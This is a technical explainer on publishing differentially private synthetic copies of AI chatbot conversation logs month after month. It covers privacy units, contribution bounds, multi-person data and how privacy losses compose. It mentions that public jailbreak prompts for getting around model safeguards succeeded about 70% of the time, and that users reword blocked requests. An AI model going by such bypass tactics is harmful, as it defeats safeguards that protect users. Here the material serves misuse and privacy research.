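# Repeated differentially private synthetic releases of AI deployment logs: how privacy losses accumulate and what researchers can still learn

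## Deployment logs, synthetic copies and what differential privacy promises

A deployment log is a record of what users asked a deployed AI model and what it answered. Safety researchers outside the developer would like to study such logs, but the developer has good reason to refuse, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague. One proposed compromise is a synthetic release, which is a published set of artificial conversations that the developer generates from the real ones. The generating procedure can have a mathematical property called differential privacy (DP), which means that the text it produces depends only slightly on any one person's data, by an amount the developer can quantify.

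Misuse changes over time, so researchers would want a new release every month or so, and each one made from the same people's logs reveals a little more about them. How these small privacy losses combine can be worked out mathematically. How much researchers can still learn once the developer has capped the total loss is less clear-cut, and much of the answer has to come from empirical work.

### What the logs hold and what researchers want from them

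*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that works on digital rights, lists what such a record can contain. The main part is the user's messages and the model's responses. The record can also include metadata such as timestamps, the model version, refusals, usage policy violations and whether the user asked for a new answer. Companies also hold user identifiers, device details and locations, but Nicholas leaves these out of the proposal because they make re-identification too likely. Even the full text of a chat can leave the user's intent unclear. Someone who wants help with an email about an unpaid bill may be running a phishing scam or may be owed money, and the log looks the same in both cases.

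Outsiders can learn what harmful help a model will give by attacking it themselves, a practice known as red-teaming, but this doesn't show how many people ask for that help or whether users move to a new trick once the developer has blocked an old one. Estimates of risk depend on how often these things happen. Nicholas gives a case from 2024, when researchers found chatbots giving wrong information about US elections and Google soon afterwards stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions. Without usage data, outsiders could not tell whether the block kept more people from false information or from ordinary facts about voting. Logs can also reveal harms that nobody thought to test for.

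WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who shared their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Its creators found that publicly available jailbreak prompts (texts designed to get around a model's safeguards) worked about 70% of the time. But its participants volunteered, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that public datasets of this kind lean toward casual use.

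The CDT report proposed three ways to close the gap. Users could donate their own chat histories, companies could publish statistics on high-risk uses, or companies could give researchers direct access to the data with technical safeguards. The safeguards included differential privacy, secure "clean rooms" and queries that the company runs on a researcher's behalf. Nicholas acknowledged that nobody had tested any of these proposals on chatbot logs, and he called for pilots. At the time, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government paper from a few months earlier, had likewise treated privacy as a principal risk of outside access and suggested privacy-enhancing technologies to reduce it.

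As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have adopted repeated differentially private synthetic releases of its conversation logs, although parts of the approach have been used separately. In spring 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let three outside groups design studies on roughly 250,000 conversations each, but the groups saw only descriptions and sizes of clusters, not real or synthetic conversations. *Urania* (2025), a paper on differentially private summaries of chatbot use, classes protections of this kind as heuristic, meaning that they may work well but no theorem limits what leaks. OpenAI regularly updates *Signals individual data* (2026), an account of how people use ChatGPT, and has described adding differentially private noise to the published figures. These releases are repeated and differentially private, but they contain statistics rather than synthetic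 conversations. Google has made differentially private synthetic text for its own use. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data Release for Topics API Outputs* (Dick, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) describes a synthetic dataset built for outside researchers from the outputs of an advertising interface, which are far simpler than conversations.

### Why removing names is not enough

The obvious shortcut is to delete names and other identifiers from the logs and publish the rest. Several experiments from 2026 measured how much private information remains after this is done.

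Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, and the median user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. The researchers then removed every message flagged as an explicit statement about the user's own demographics and used an openly available language model to predict each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. Its weighted F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The model misclassified half of the women as men and never correctly predicted the age bracket of a user aged 45 or over. Redaction therefore still left users at risk of having their demographics exposed or being mislabeled.

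*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could identify individual users, which takes much more than knowing their country. The simulated attacker has older conversations whose authors are known and tries to match new, anonymous conversations to them by numerical similarity of the text. It correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of WildChat users and for 50–75% of users in a set of conversations with coding agents, while wrongly matching no more than 10% of people who were not in the database. The coding-agent result is based on only about 30 users. Software that rewrote the prompts to hide personal details and style made almost no difference.

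An attacker of that sort needs an archive of identified chats, which a chatbot provider has and most outsiders lack, but outsiders can search the web. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, with some details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model with web search on the 24 interviews in which a scientist appeared to discuss published work. It found the actual publication for six, some of them theses, which have a single author. Each attempt cost under $0.50 and took about four minutes. The participants had consented to public release, and Anthropic told Li that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Interviews that ask scientists to describe a project are also easier to trace than the average chat. But Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*,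 report that AI agents also traced redacted conversations between people and AI systems to specific individuals, by checking small contextual cues against public sources. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched pseudonymous online profiles. Their best method found up to 68% of the true matches at 90% precision, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

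These rates vary a great deal with the data, and none of them translates directly into a risk for a particular log. The concern for a developer is that attacks will improve. A published dataset stays published, and whoever attacks it in five years will have better tools than Li had. Redaction therefore depends on guessing which details future attackers will be able to use.

### Why a synthetic copy can still leak

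Synthetic conversations can expose real users' private details even though no real person wrote them, depending on how the developer makes them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, separates methods that never touch real data from methods that do. A developer can ask a language model to invent a conversation in which a user seeks help with a scam. That exposes nobody, but it doesn't show how often real users do this or how they phrase it. To carry such information, the generator (the model or procedure that writes the artificial conversations) has to learn from the logs, and its output can then also reveal private details.

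Synthetic conversations can leak private information from the logs in two ways. First, language models memorize parts of their training data, so a generator trained on logs may reproduce a real message nearly word for word. A developer could search the output for near-copies and delete them. Second, synthetic text can reveal something about a user without copying any of their messages, and deleting near-copies doesn't prevent this. Suppose only one user has been asking about a dispute at a small veterinary clinic. If the synthetic set contains conversations about such disputes, anyone who knows the user can infer that they asked about one, even if the wording is entirely new. Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that synthetic data is private by nature "a common and dangerous misconception".

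Inspecting the finished text therefore cannot show whether it is safe, because safety depends on how the procedure would have behaved if that one user had never used the chatbot. Differential privacy limits how much that behavior could differ from the procedure's behavior with the user's data included.

### The definition

Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains a certain person's data and the other does not. These are neighbouring datasets; call them D and D′. (What counts as "a person's data", a single message or everything from one account, is a choice the developer must make, and the chosen item is the privacy unit.) Let M be a randomized procedure that turns a dataset into a release. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible releases,

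Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The two datasets may swap roles, so the inequality holds in both directions. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person can change the probability of any outcome, to at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.65 at ε = 0.5 and 2.72 at ε = 1. A smaller epsilon sets a stricter limit. For any delta below 1, a procedure must use randomness to satisfy the inequality unless it ignores the data.

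Delta (δ) is a small additive allowance for outcomes where the e^ε bound fails, and those failures can be severe. A procedure that publishes each user's entire log with probability delta, independently of the others, and otherwise publishes nothing satisfies the definition with epsilon = 0. Delta must therefore be tiny. Ponomareva and colleagues say it is usually kept below 1/n, where n is the number of privacy units, for example at 1/n^1.1, which is about 1.5 × 10^-6 for 200,000 users.

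How does a procedure meet such a condition? The simplest case is a single number. Imagine a developer with 200,000 users in a given month, 500 of them flagged for one kind of misuse, who wants to publish how many users were flagged. Adding or removing one user changes the count by at most 1. This largest possible change is the sensitivity of the count, and it determines how much noise the developer needs. The Gaussian mechanism adds a random number drawn from a bell curve around zero, whose standard deviation is the sensitivity multiplied by a factor σ. For epsilon below 1 a sufficient value is

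σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With delta = 10^-6 and epsilon just under 1, σ is about 5.3. The developer might publish 497 or 508. It can also publish the formula, because only the random draw has to stay secret, and researchers then know that the true figure is probably within about ten of the published one.

If the developer instead counts flagged conversations rather than flagged users, and one user can have up to 20 of them in the month, the sensitivity rises to 20 and the standard deviation to about 106. The developer can reduce both by imposing a contribution bound, a limit on how much of one user's data may be included, but this leaves out some of the heaviest users' activity.

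Once delta is fixed, the amount of noise does not depend on the number of users. An error of about five is a minor problem in a count of 500 flagged users, but it would make the count for a rarer misuse, with eight flagged users, too inaccurate to be useful. Both groups have the same privacy protection.

### What someone with the release can find out

Epsilon is an awkward quantity to have intuitions about. It becomes easier with an adversary in view: someone who wants to know whether a particular person is in the data, studies the release with whatever method they like, and answers yes or no. Let S be the set of all releases on which this tester says yes. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the chance of a yes when the person is present, the true-positive rate, and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the chance of a yes when the person is absent, the false-positive rate. The definition turns directly into

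true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

At epsilon = 1, a tester who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate can detect a person who is in the data at most about 2.7% of the time, compared with 1% for pure guessing. If the tester accepts a 50% false-alarm rate, the detection rate cannot exceed about 82%, a limit that comes from applying the inequality to the "no" answers.

The protection weakens quickly as epsilon grows. With 1% false alarms, the ceiling is about 20% at epsilon = 3 and above 99% at epsilon = 5, which is no meaningful limit. Yet Ponomareva and colleagues call values below ten reasonable and reserve "strong" for values under one. Practitioners can defend the larger values by arguing that real attacks usually achieve much less than the theorem allows, and the survey recommends testing releases against realistic attacks for this reason. Any reassurance from such tests, however,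 depends on the weakness of today's attackers, as redaction did.

At a small epsilon, the guarantee is strong enough without such help. It holds even in the worst case, against a tester who already knows every other record in the dataset, has unlimited computing power, and can consult any outside source. Those sources include web searches like Li's, archives like the one Pham and colleagues gave their attacker, and language models that do not exist yet. The guarantee also does not depend on what the data look like, so the inequality is just as strict for 200 users as for 200,000, and for long conversations as for single numbers. It does not prevent people from drawing conclusions from general patterns. If a release shows that people who ask a certain kind of question mostly work in one industry, a reader can apply that to anyone, including people who have never used the chatbot.

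High-dimensional data and small samples don't weaken the privacy guarantee, but they can make the synthetic data less useful. Describing how conversations vary takes an enormous number of quantities, and the procedure has to add noise wherever it measures the real data. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that this noise can easily overwhelm the signal. A developer with disappointing synthetic data then has a strong incentive to weaken privacy protection to improve it, by raising epsilon, protecting single messages instead of people, or tuning the generator on the real logs without counting the added privacy loss. The first two give a guarantee that is true but protects people less, and the third makes the stated guarantee false.

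### What researchers may do with a release, and what a second one changes

Researchers can analyze a release in any way without further privacy loss, as long as they don't use the original logs again. This is called the post-processing property, and it follows directly from the definition. Suppose a researcher applies a computation f to the release. The result is in a set T exactly when the release is in the set of inputs that f maps to T, and the definition already covers every set of releases. If f uses randomness of its own, the same argument holds for each possible outcome of that randomness, and therefore on average.

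In practice this is the main attraction of synthetic data over a system that answers one query at a time. A hundred research groups can download the same set, label it by hand, train classifiers on it and debate it publicly without any further privacy loss to the users in the logs. In *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data*, Kurakin and Ponomareva (2024) describe how Google used this property internally to train a safety classifier for mobile devices. Engineers fine-tuned a language model on unsafe content with a differentially private training algorithm, then trained the classifier on synthetic examples generated by that model. Because the fine-tuning step was differentially private, everything after it was too, so the engineers could filter and mix the synthetic examples freely. They suggest the same approach for organizations that want to share sensitive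 data with outside researchers. A developer who trains a generator this way can also produce as many artificial conversations as anyone wants.

All of this covers one pass over the logs. If the developer returns to them next month to capture what has changed, that is a new computation on real data, and the post-processing guarantee doesn't cover it. Many of the same people will appear in the logs again, even though much of the data will be new. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) touches on this problem for a system without a formal privacy guarantee. Anthropic judged that an attacker would gain little from combining its three studies, because each drew its own random sample from its own time window. It added that it would revisit this judgement if it ran several studies on one sample or supported research that follows usage over time.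 A monthly series for studying misuse would also follow usage over time.

Suppose the developer with 200,000 users publishes a synthetic dataset every month for a year. It sets the privacy loss of each release at rho = 0.02 and allows a delta of 10^-6 for the whole series. Rho is the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant of the definition well suited to Gaussian noise. Publishing a single count of flagged users with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5 would have the same privacy loss. On its own, one monthly release corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.07 and would limit a tester to roughly the 2.7% worked out above.

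But a tester can combine releases. Someone who talks to the chatbot all year is in the source data of all twelve monthly releases, and a tester can keep every one. If the developer published only the count each month and the true figure stayed at 500, averaging the twelve noisy versions would reduce the error from 5 to about 1.4. Synthetic conversations are harder to average, but the guarantee has to hold even against a tester who finds a way to combine them. The developer therefore needs to calculate the cumulative privacy loss, which determines the guarantee that still holds for that user when someone has all twelve releases.

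## What counts as one person's data in a conversation log

Before the developer can add up twelve monthly privacy losses, it has to decide what unit of data each loss refers to. This privacy unit can be as small as a message or as large as everything a person has ever typed, and an epsilon of 1 can be a strong guarantee or almost none, depending on the choice. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, most papers on private synthetic text don't discuss the unit, which suggests that they protect single training examples.

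### Four units and one hard case

In differential privacy, neighbouring datasets differ in one unit of data, and four units are plausible for a conversation log. Message-level privacy covers one message, and conversation-level privacy covers one conversation, including all its turns. User-month privacy covers everything one account wrote in one calendar month, and user-level privacy covers everything the account wrote over the whole series.

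Suppose a user mentions their chronic illness in forty conversations over a year, at least one every month, with three messages about it in each. An acquaintance who has the releases wants to know whether this user is ill. To hide the answer, the releases must look much the same whether the logs contain all forty conversations or none of them. Only user-level privacy compares those two versions of the logs directly.

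The case is plausible. In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected, people disclosed personal information at a fairly steady rate, with an average of 52.2% of the messages containing it in the first half of a history. Physical health accounted for 3.9% of these messages, or roughly 16,600, and mental health for another 1.4%. Zaman and Garimella did not count how often a user repeated the same fact, but someone with a chronic illness has reason to mention it again.

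A guarantee for a small unit still implies something about a larger one, through a result known as group privacy. Take a dataset D₀ and remove k records one at a time, which gives D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₖ. Each step is a comparison between neighbours, so for a pure guarantee (one with delta = 0) the inequalities chain together:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S].

Removing k records therefore multiplies epsilon by k. For the user with the illness, an epsilon of 1 per unit gives:

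| Privacy unit | Units that mention the illness | Epsilon for the illness as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 120 | 120 |
| Conversation | 40 | 40 |
| User-month | 12 | 12 |
| User | 1 | 1 |

### What a conversation-level guarantee is worth to a frequent user

At epsilon = 40, the factor e^ε is about 2 × 10^17, which is too large to be a useful limit. Protection is lost well before that. Three conversations on the same subject already bring epsilon to 3, and with five there is no meaningful limit on what a tester can infer. The guarantee is therefore strong for a user who mentioned the illness once. If a user mentioned it forty times, the guarantee still hides whether any particular one of those conversations took place, but it does little to keep the illness secret.

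A nonzero delta weakens the guarantee further, because delta also grows, to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) for k conversations. With epsilon = 1 and delta = 10^-6, this value exceeds 1 at the fifteenth conversation, and from then on any procedure satisfies the inequality.

Group privacy gives an upper limit on the leak, but the actual leak can be smaller. In a set of synthetic conversations drawn from 200,000 users, one person's forty conversations might leave no visible trace. They can still show up in a simple statistic. Suppose the developer counts conversations about a rare illness and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. One conversation moves the count by 1, which the noise hides, but forty move it by eight standard deviations. Rho for a Gaussian count is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations, so it grows with the square of the number of conversations,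 from 0.02 for one to 32 for forty.

A conversation-level guarantee can still protect frequent users if epsilon is small enough. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how people used Google's Gemini to make and edit images, based on 2.1 million conversations from a 90-day period. The study protects single conversations, with a total epsilon of at most 0.04 and delta = 0 across all published statistics. By group privacy, someone with forty conversations in the source data has an epsilon of at most 1.6, which is still a meaningful limit. But these statistics describe very large groups of conversations. Synthetic text usually needs a much larger epsilon, and multiplying that by forty would leave no meaningful protection. *Urania*, which introduced the method behind the Gemini study, lists user-level privacy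 and the handling of continually arriving conversations as open problems.

Splitting long conversations can unintentionally weaken the unit of privacy. A developer may cut a conversation that is too long for the generator into pieces and treat each piece as a training example. A training algorithm that limits the influence of each example then protects each piece rather than the whole conversation. Splitting also makes the dataset appear larger, which makes a given epsilon easier to reach, so Ponomareva and colleagues regard comparisons between results for different text units as largely meaningless.

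### Limiting what heavy users contribute

*Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) explains that the noise needed for user-level privacy typically depends on the largest number of records that any single user contributes. With a contribution bound of b, the developer keeps at most b conversations from each account. Neighbouring datasets then differ in at most b conversations, so a procedure with a conversation-level epsilon of 1/b has a user-level epsilon of 1. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a tighter calculation that needs less noise for the most common private training algorithm, and they suggest the median number of records per user as a value for b.

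Suppose that in one month, 450 of the 500 flagged users have two flagged conversations each and the other 50 have sixty each. The 50 heavy users account for 77% of the 3,900 flagged conversations. With a bound of b = 4, only 1,100 conversations remain, and the heavy users' share falls to 18%. A researcher would conclude that this misuse is mostly occasional, when most of it comes from a few persistent people.

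Raising the bound to 60 would keep everything, but at rho = 0.02 the standard deviation of the noise would rise from 20 to 300. This count would still be more accurate overall, since an error of 300 does less harm than a shortfall of 2,800. But the developer would have to add the same noise to every other count made under that bound, and a rarer misuse with forty flagged conversations would be too small to detect.

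Heavy users may be the people misuse researchers most need to see, because someone who runs a scam at scale, or rewords a blocked request until it works, will produce many conversations. This is a conjecture that the literature on contribution bounds doesn't test. If it is right, limiting each user's contribution removes some of the evidence these researchers most need. The limit also breaks up sequences, since four conversations picked at random from a user's sixty may not include both a blocked request and what the user tried next.

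Several adjustments soften the loss:

- The developer can choose which conversations to keep. As long as the choice for each account depends only on that account's data, it costs no privacy, so the developer could keep flagged conversations first. Misuse would then be over-represented in the release.
- It can publish a noisy count of the flagged users who reached the bound. One person changes that number by at most 1, so it needs little noise, though it does use some of the privacy budget.
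- With some generation methods it can keep all of a heavy user's conversations and give each less weight. In private evolution, where real conversations vote for the synthetic ones they most resemble, the developer can scale down one user's votes so that together they count as one.

*Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Privacy* (George, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) describes another way to reduce the error that privacy adds. Its algorithm estimates an average from a stream in which users contribute repeatedly, and it combines each user's samples before adding noise. The error due to privacy then grows with the square root of the largest number of samples from any one user, instead of with the number itself. The algorithm also leaves out surplus samples from the most active users and holds back a new answer until enough different people have contributed. But the reduction in error depends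 on every sample coming from the same distribution, so that each user's average stays close to everyone else's. People who misuse a chatbot differ from other users, so the step that trims unusual averages would trim theirs.

These drawbacks tempt the developer to choose a smaller privacy unit. Ponomareva and colleagues say that private fine-tuning of a language model typically needs tens of thousands of privacy units. The example has only 500 flagged users, but their 3,900 conversations contain 31,200 messages, at eight messages per conversation. A message-level guarantee would therefore nominally meet that requirement, though the data would still come from the same 500 people.

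### People the account system does not see

Even "user-level" slightly overstates the protection, because the developer sees accounts, not people. Someone with two accounts counts as two units, so group privacy raises an epsilon of 1 to 2, and the contribution bound allows twice as much of that person's data. This matters little for most people but could matter more for someone who opens a new account each time the developer bans the old one. If a couple share one account, both are covered because the account is one unit, but they also share one contribution bound, so the release contains less from each of them.

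Many people in the logs have no account at all. McMurray and Tirmazi (2025), in *Whistledown*, a company whitepaper about disguising personal details in prompts, observe that the privacy problem is especially acute when users discuss friends, coworkers or adversaries. If just one user writes about a coworker's divorce, the user-level guarantee covers the coworker as well, because everything that user wrote belongs to one unit. It weakens once several users write about the same person. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a family whose members each ask about one relative's medical condition. With five such users, an epsilon of 1 becomes 5 for the relative, and the limit on a tester is practically gone. In misuse data this situation may be common. If thirty pupils ask a chatbot for insults about the same classmate, the classmate's epsilon is 30, and the classmate may never have used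 the chatbot. (Facts that spread across users are one instance of correlated data, a broader weakness of the guarantee.)

A developer might count such a conversation as belonging to everyone it concerns. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) work out a version of this for emails in *It's My Data Too*. Suppose Alice writes to Bob that she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If the email counts only as Alice's, a privacy guarantee for Bob's data doesn't cover it. Ganesh and colleagues therefore attribute each email to its sender and all its recipients, which they call multi-attribution. The dataset then becomes a hypergraph, a network in which each person is a point and each record is a link that can join any number of points.

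Two datasets are then neighbours if they have the same hypergraph but differ arbitrarily in the content of every record attached to one person. Ganesh and colleagues call the resulting guarantee fixed-graph differential privacy. Under this guarantee, a model trained on the emails would be nearly the same if someone had replaced the text of every email Bob sent or received. The guarantee covers the content of the records but does not formally cover who wrote to whom. A stronger definition would remove Bob and all his links, but no known method for it would scale to training even a modest language model.

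Contribution bounds are harder to apply when a record is attached to several people, because it uses up part of each person's allowance. Finding the largest set of records that respects all the bounds is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for solving it exactly in general. Ganesh and colleagues instead sort the records by number of people, starting with the fewest, and add each one unless somebody attached to it has already reached the bound. On a dataset of 1.9 million abstracts of scientific papers, each attached to its authors, a bound of two kept 370,019. An exact solver kept only about 1% more, so nearly all of the loss, which is more than three-quarters of the data, comes from the bound rather than the procedure. The remaining data is skewed toward papers with few authors. A model trained on it did noticeably worse than one trained with the same noise on a random selection of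 equal size.

*Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem for very large datasets by splitting the work across many machines. In each round, the algorithm proposes records on behalf of every user and adds a record only if it proposed that record for all of its owners.

Multi-attribution could help with chat logs where the system already records who took part, such as group chats or shared workspaces, but it does much less for people named only in free text. Ganesh and colleagues assume that a list of the people attached to each record is readily available, as it is in an email header. For ordinary chats, the developer would have to build that list from the text, deciding whether "Sam", "my manager" and "S." are the same person and whether another user's Sam is somebody else. Anyone left off the list would have only the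 protection given to the accounts that mention them.

The fixed-graph guarantee depends on choosing the records without looking at their content. If the developer infers the links from the text, replacing the text changes the links and therefore which records are selected, so the proof no longer applies. Even with perfect links, a bound would tend to drop conversations that mention many people, which might include some of the worst cases of harassment.

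### When one person's arrival moves everyone else

The definitions so far assume that removing one person's data doesn't move anyone else's records. George and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for streams. They define two streams as user-level neighbours if they differ only at time steps belonging to one user, so that user's values may change but the time steps they occupy may not.

Andersson, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation*, consider streams in which one person's arrival can delay other people's records. If a system processes one record per time step and two people arrive together, one has to wait. That person may take the next person's slot, and the delay passes down the line until it reaches an empty step. Two streams are edit-neighbouring if one results from inserting a record into the other, with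 each record after it moving one step later until an empty step absorbs the shift. If no later step is empty, the last record drops out.

For example, inserting a 1 at the start of the stream 0, 1, 0, 1, (empty), 0 turns it into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Adding this one person changes five of the six positions.

This matters for methods that publish a noisy running total. Andersson and colleagues prove that if the noise doesn't depend on the data, then for small ε the error over T steps must grow at least roughly as T^(1/3)/ε^(2/3). Under the usual definition it grows only with powers of log T. They also construct a counter that groups the records into stretches of random length. The random boundaries can hide a shift of one step, which reduces the error to nearly its usual size. In a simulation with 10,000 steps and a regular rhythm in the data, an attacker tried to tell whether someone had joined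 at the start. To hold the attacker to about 55% correct guesses, two standard counters needed three and nine times as much error as the new one.

A developer that publishes monthly can avoid the problem if it assigns each conversation to a month by its start time and processes every conversation in that month. Adding a user then changes only the months in which that user was active. The order of conversations within a month has no effect as long as the procedure treats them as an unordered set.

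Calendar labels alone don't confine a person's effect to one release. If the developer issues a release after every million conversations, one extra conversation moves the boundary of every later release. An extra conversation can also affect later releases if the developer can process only a fixed number per month and carries the overflow forward. Someone who used the chatbot once, in January, would push a conversation from January into February, another from February into March, and so on until a month with spare capacity. Dropping the overflow keeps the effect within January but loses data, and Andersson and colleagues warn that the lost records may not be typical, since people who arrive late in a burst can differ from those who arrive early.

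### Renewing the budget every month

Once the months are cleanly separated, the user-month is an attractive unit because the privacy budget resets every month. The releases can continue for years at the same quality, and researchers can compare this March with last March without wondering whether the noise has changed. Under a fixed user-level budget for all time, each release uses up part of a regular user's remaining budget, so the developer eventually has to stop using that person's conversations, add more noise or end the series.

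This guarantee is also adequate for many people. If someone uses the chatbot in only one month, a single unit contains everything they wrote, so user-month and user-level privacy are the same for them. The unit also covers a secret that comes up in only one month, such as a job interview or a short illness, no matter how many conversations mention it.

Renewing the budget each month does not undo a user's earlier exposure. The releases from January to November are still public in December, and a user who mentions a chronic illness every month has contributed that fact to all twelve. At a pure epsilon of 1 per month, the bound on the privacy loss for the illness is 12 after one year and 24 after two. For Gaussian noise, accounting methods suited to returning users give smaller totals, but these also keep growing. The people who rely on the chatbot most steadily have the weakest protection.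 Ponomareva and colleagues accept units such as the user-month for some applications, particularly if the developer also tests the releases against realistic attacks, but they recommend user-level or larger units wherever possible.

Some methods let a developer publish guarantees for several units at once, such as a strict one for each user-month and a weaker one for a user who appears in every release. In the running example, rho = 0.02 is the loss for one user-month, because each release counts everything an account wrote that month as one unit. Publishing only that figure can make the protection look much stronger than it is for someone who uses the chatbot all year.

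## How privacy losses add up over separate releases

Releases that are harmless individually can reveal private information when combined. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who regularly receives a count of employees in cancer treatment. The count includes no names, but if it rises by one on the day a new person is hired, the employer learns something about that person.

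Composition theorems combine the privacy losses of single releases into a cumulative privacy loss. For the same twelve releases, two theorems can give totals that differ by a factor of more than three, so a developer needs to know which theorem fits its releases.

### The privacy loss of a single release

Take two neighbouring datasets, one with a certain user's data and one without. Let P(y) be the probability that the procedure publishes y from the first, and Q(y) the probability that it publishes y from the second. If the user is in the data, the privacy loss of the release is

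Z = ln(P(y) / Q(y)), with y drawn from P.

Z is a random variable because y depends on the noise. It measures how strongly the published result points to the user's presence. Seeing the release multiplies a tester's prior odds that the user is present by e^Z. A negative Z means that the noise made the result point wrongly to the user's absence.

In the running example, suppose the true count of flagged users is 500 with this user and 499 without, and the developer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. The formula for two bell curves gives Z = (2y − 999)/50, where y is the published count. If the developer publishes 510, Z is 0.42 and the tester's odds rise by a factor of about 1.5. If it publishes 490, Z is −0.38 and the odds fall by about a third, even though the user is in the data. Over all possible noise, Z follows a bell curve with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.2.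 The mean is rho, and the variance, here 0.04, is always twice rho.

Differential privacy limits Z. A procedure satisfies pure ε-differential privacy if Z can never exceed ε for any pair of neighbours. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if Z exceeds ε with probability at most δ, though the exact condition is slightly weaker. Z is all a tester needs from the release, because the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no test beats answering yes whenever P(y)/Q(y) exceeds some threshold.

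### Adding the worst cases

The oldest rule, basic composition, says that k releases with a pure epsilon each have a pure epsilon of kε together. The proof takes one line. If the developer draws fresh noise for each release, the probability of a whole series y₁, …, yₖ is the product of the separate probabilities, so

P(y₁, …, yₖ) / Q(y₁, …, yₖ) = [P₁(y₁)/Q₁(y₁)] · … · [Pₖ(yₖ)/Qₖ(yₖ)] ≤ e^ε · … · e^ε = e^(kε).

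Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the privacy loss of the series is Z₁ + … + Zₖ. If no term exceeds ε, the sum can't exceed kε. If each release has a nonzero δ, the deltas also add up, to kδ.

No tighter rule than this one is possible for pure guarantees. Steinke shows this with Laplace noise, a sharply peaked alternative to Gaussian noise that satisfies a pure guarantee. If one user raises each of k counts by 1 and every draw of noise is positive, the loss is exactly kε. The chance that every draw is positive is 1 in 4,096 for twelve releases, and for 120 releases it almost never happens. But a guarantee with delta = 0 has to cover every outcome, however rare.

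### Why random losses partly cancel

If the developer accepts a small delta, it can leave the rarest outcomes out of the calculation, and the total can be much lower. This is because a release's possible outputs cannot all be evidence that the user is present. If every output y had a loss of exactly ε, then P(y) would equal e^ε · Q(y). Summing over all y would give 1 = e^ε, which is only possible if ε = 0. Outputs that favour presence must therefore be balanced by outputs that favour absence, and Steinke shows that the average loss is at most ε²/2, which is much less than ε when ε is small.

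Over k releases, the total privacy loss averages at most kε²/2. Its standard deviation is at most ε√k, growing only with the square root of k because the losses are independent. For 120 releases at ε = 0.1, the total loss has an average of at most 0.6 and a standard deviation of at most 1.1, compared with a worst case of 12.

In 2010 Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan turned this into the advanced composition theorem. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give it in this form: k releases that each satisfy (ε, δ) together satisfy (ε′, kδ + δ′), where the developer may choose any δ′ above zero and

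ε′ = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)).

The first term is an upper limit on the average loss, and Steinke's version replaces it with the smaller kε²/2. The second term grows with the square root of k.

Kairouz and colleagues also found the exact answer for releases with identical parameters. They showed that every procedure with a pure epsilon is at most as revealing as one very simple procedure, which answers the question "is this user in the data?" truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise lies. Its loss is +ε after a true answer and −ε after a lie. The total loss of k such answers depends only on the number ℓ of true ones, so the smallest possible delta for a given ε′ is a sum over a binomial distribution:

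δ′ = Σ (k choose ℓ) · e^(ℓε) / (1 + e^ε)^k · max(0, 1 − e^(ε′ − (2ℓ−k)ε)), for ℓ from 0 to k.

The table compares the rules for two series with the same sum of epsilons, at δ′ = 10^-6.

| Rule | 12 releases at ε = 1 | 120 releases at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition (δ′ = 0) | 12 | 12 |
| Advanced composition, 2010 | 38.8 | 7.0 |
| Advanced composition, Steinke's version | 24.2 | 6.4 |
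| Optimal composition | just under 12 | 5.3 |

For the twelve large releases, the advanced formula gives a total three times as large as simple addition does. The formula is still correct, since it only gives an upper limit, but it is useless here. Even the optimal theorem does not improve on simple addition. At ε = 1 the simple procedure gives the true answer 73% of the time, so the probability of twelve true answers in a row is 2.3%, which is too high to ignore when delta is one in a million.

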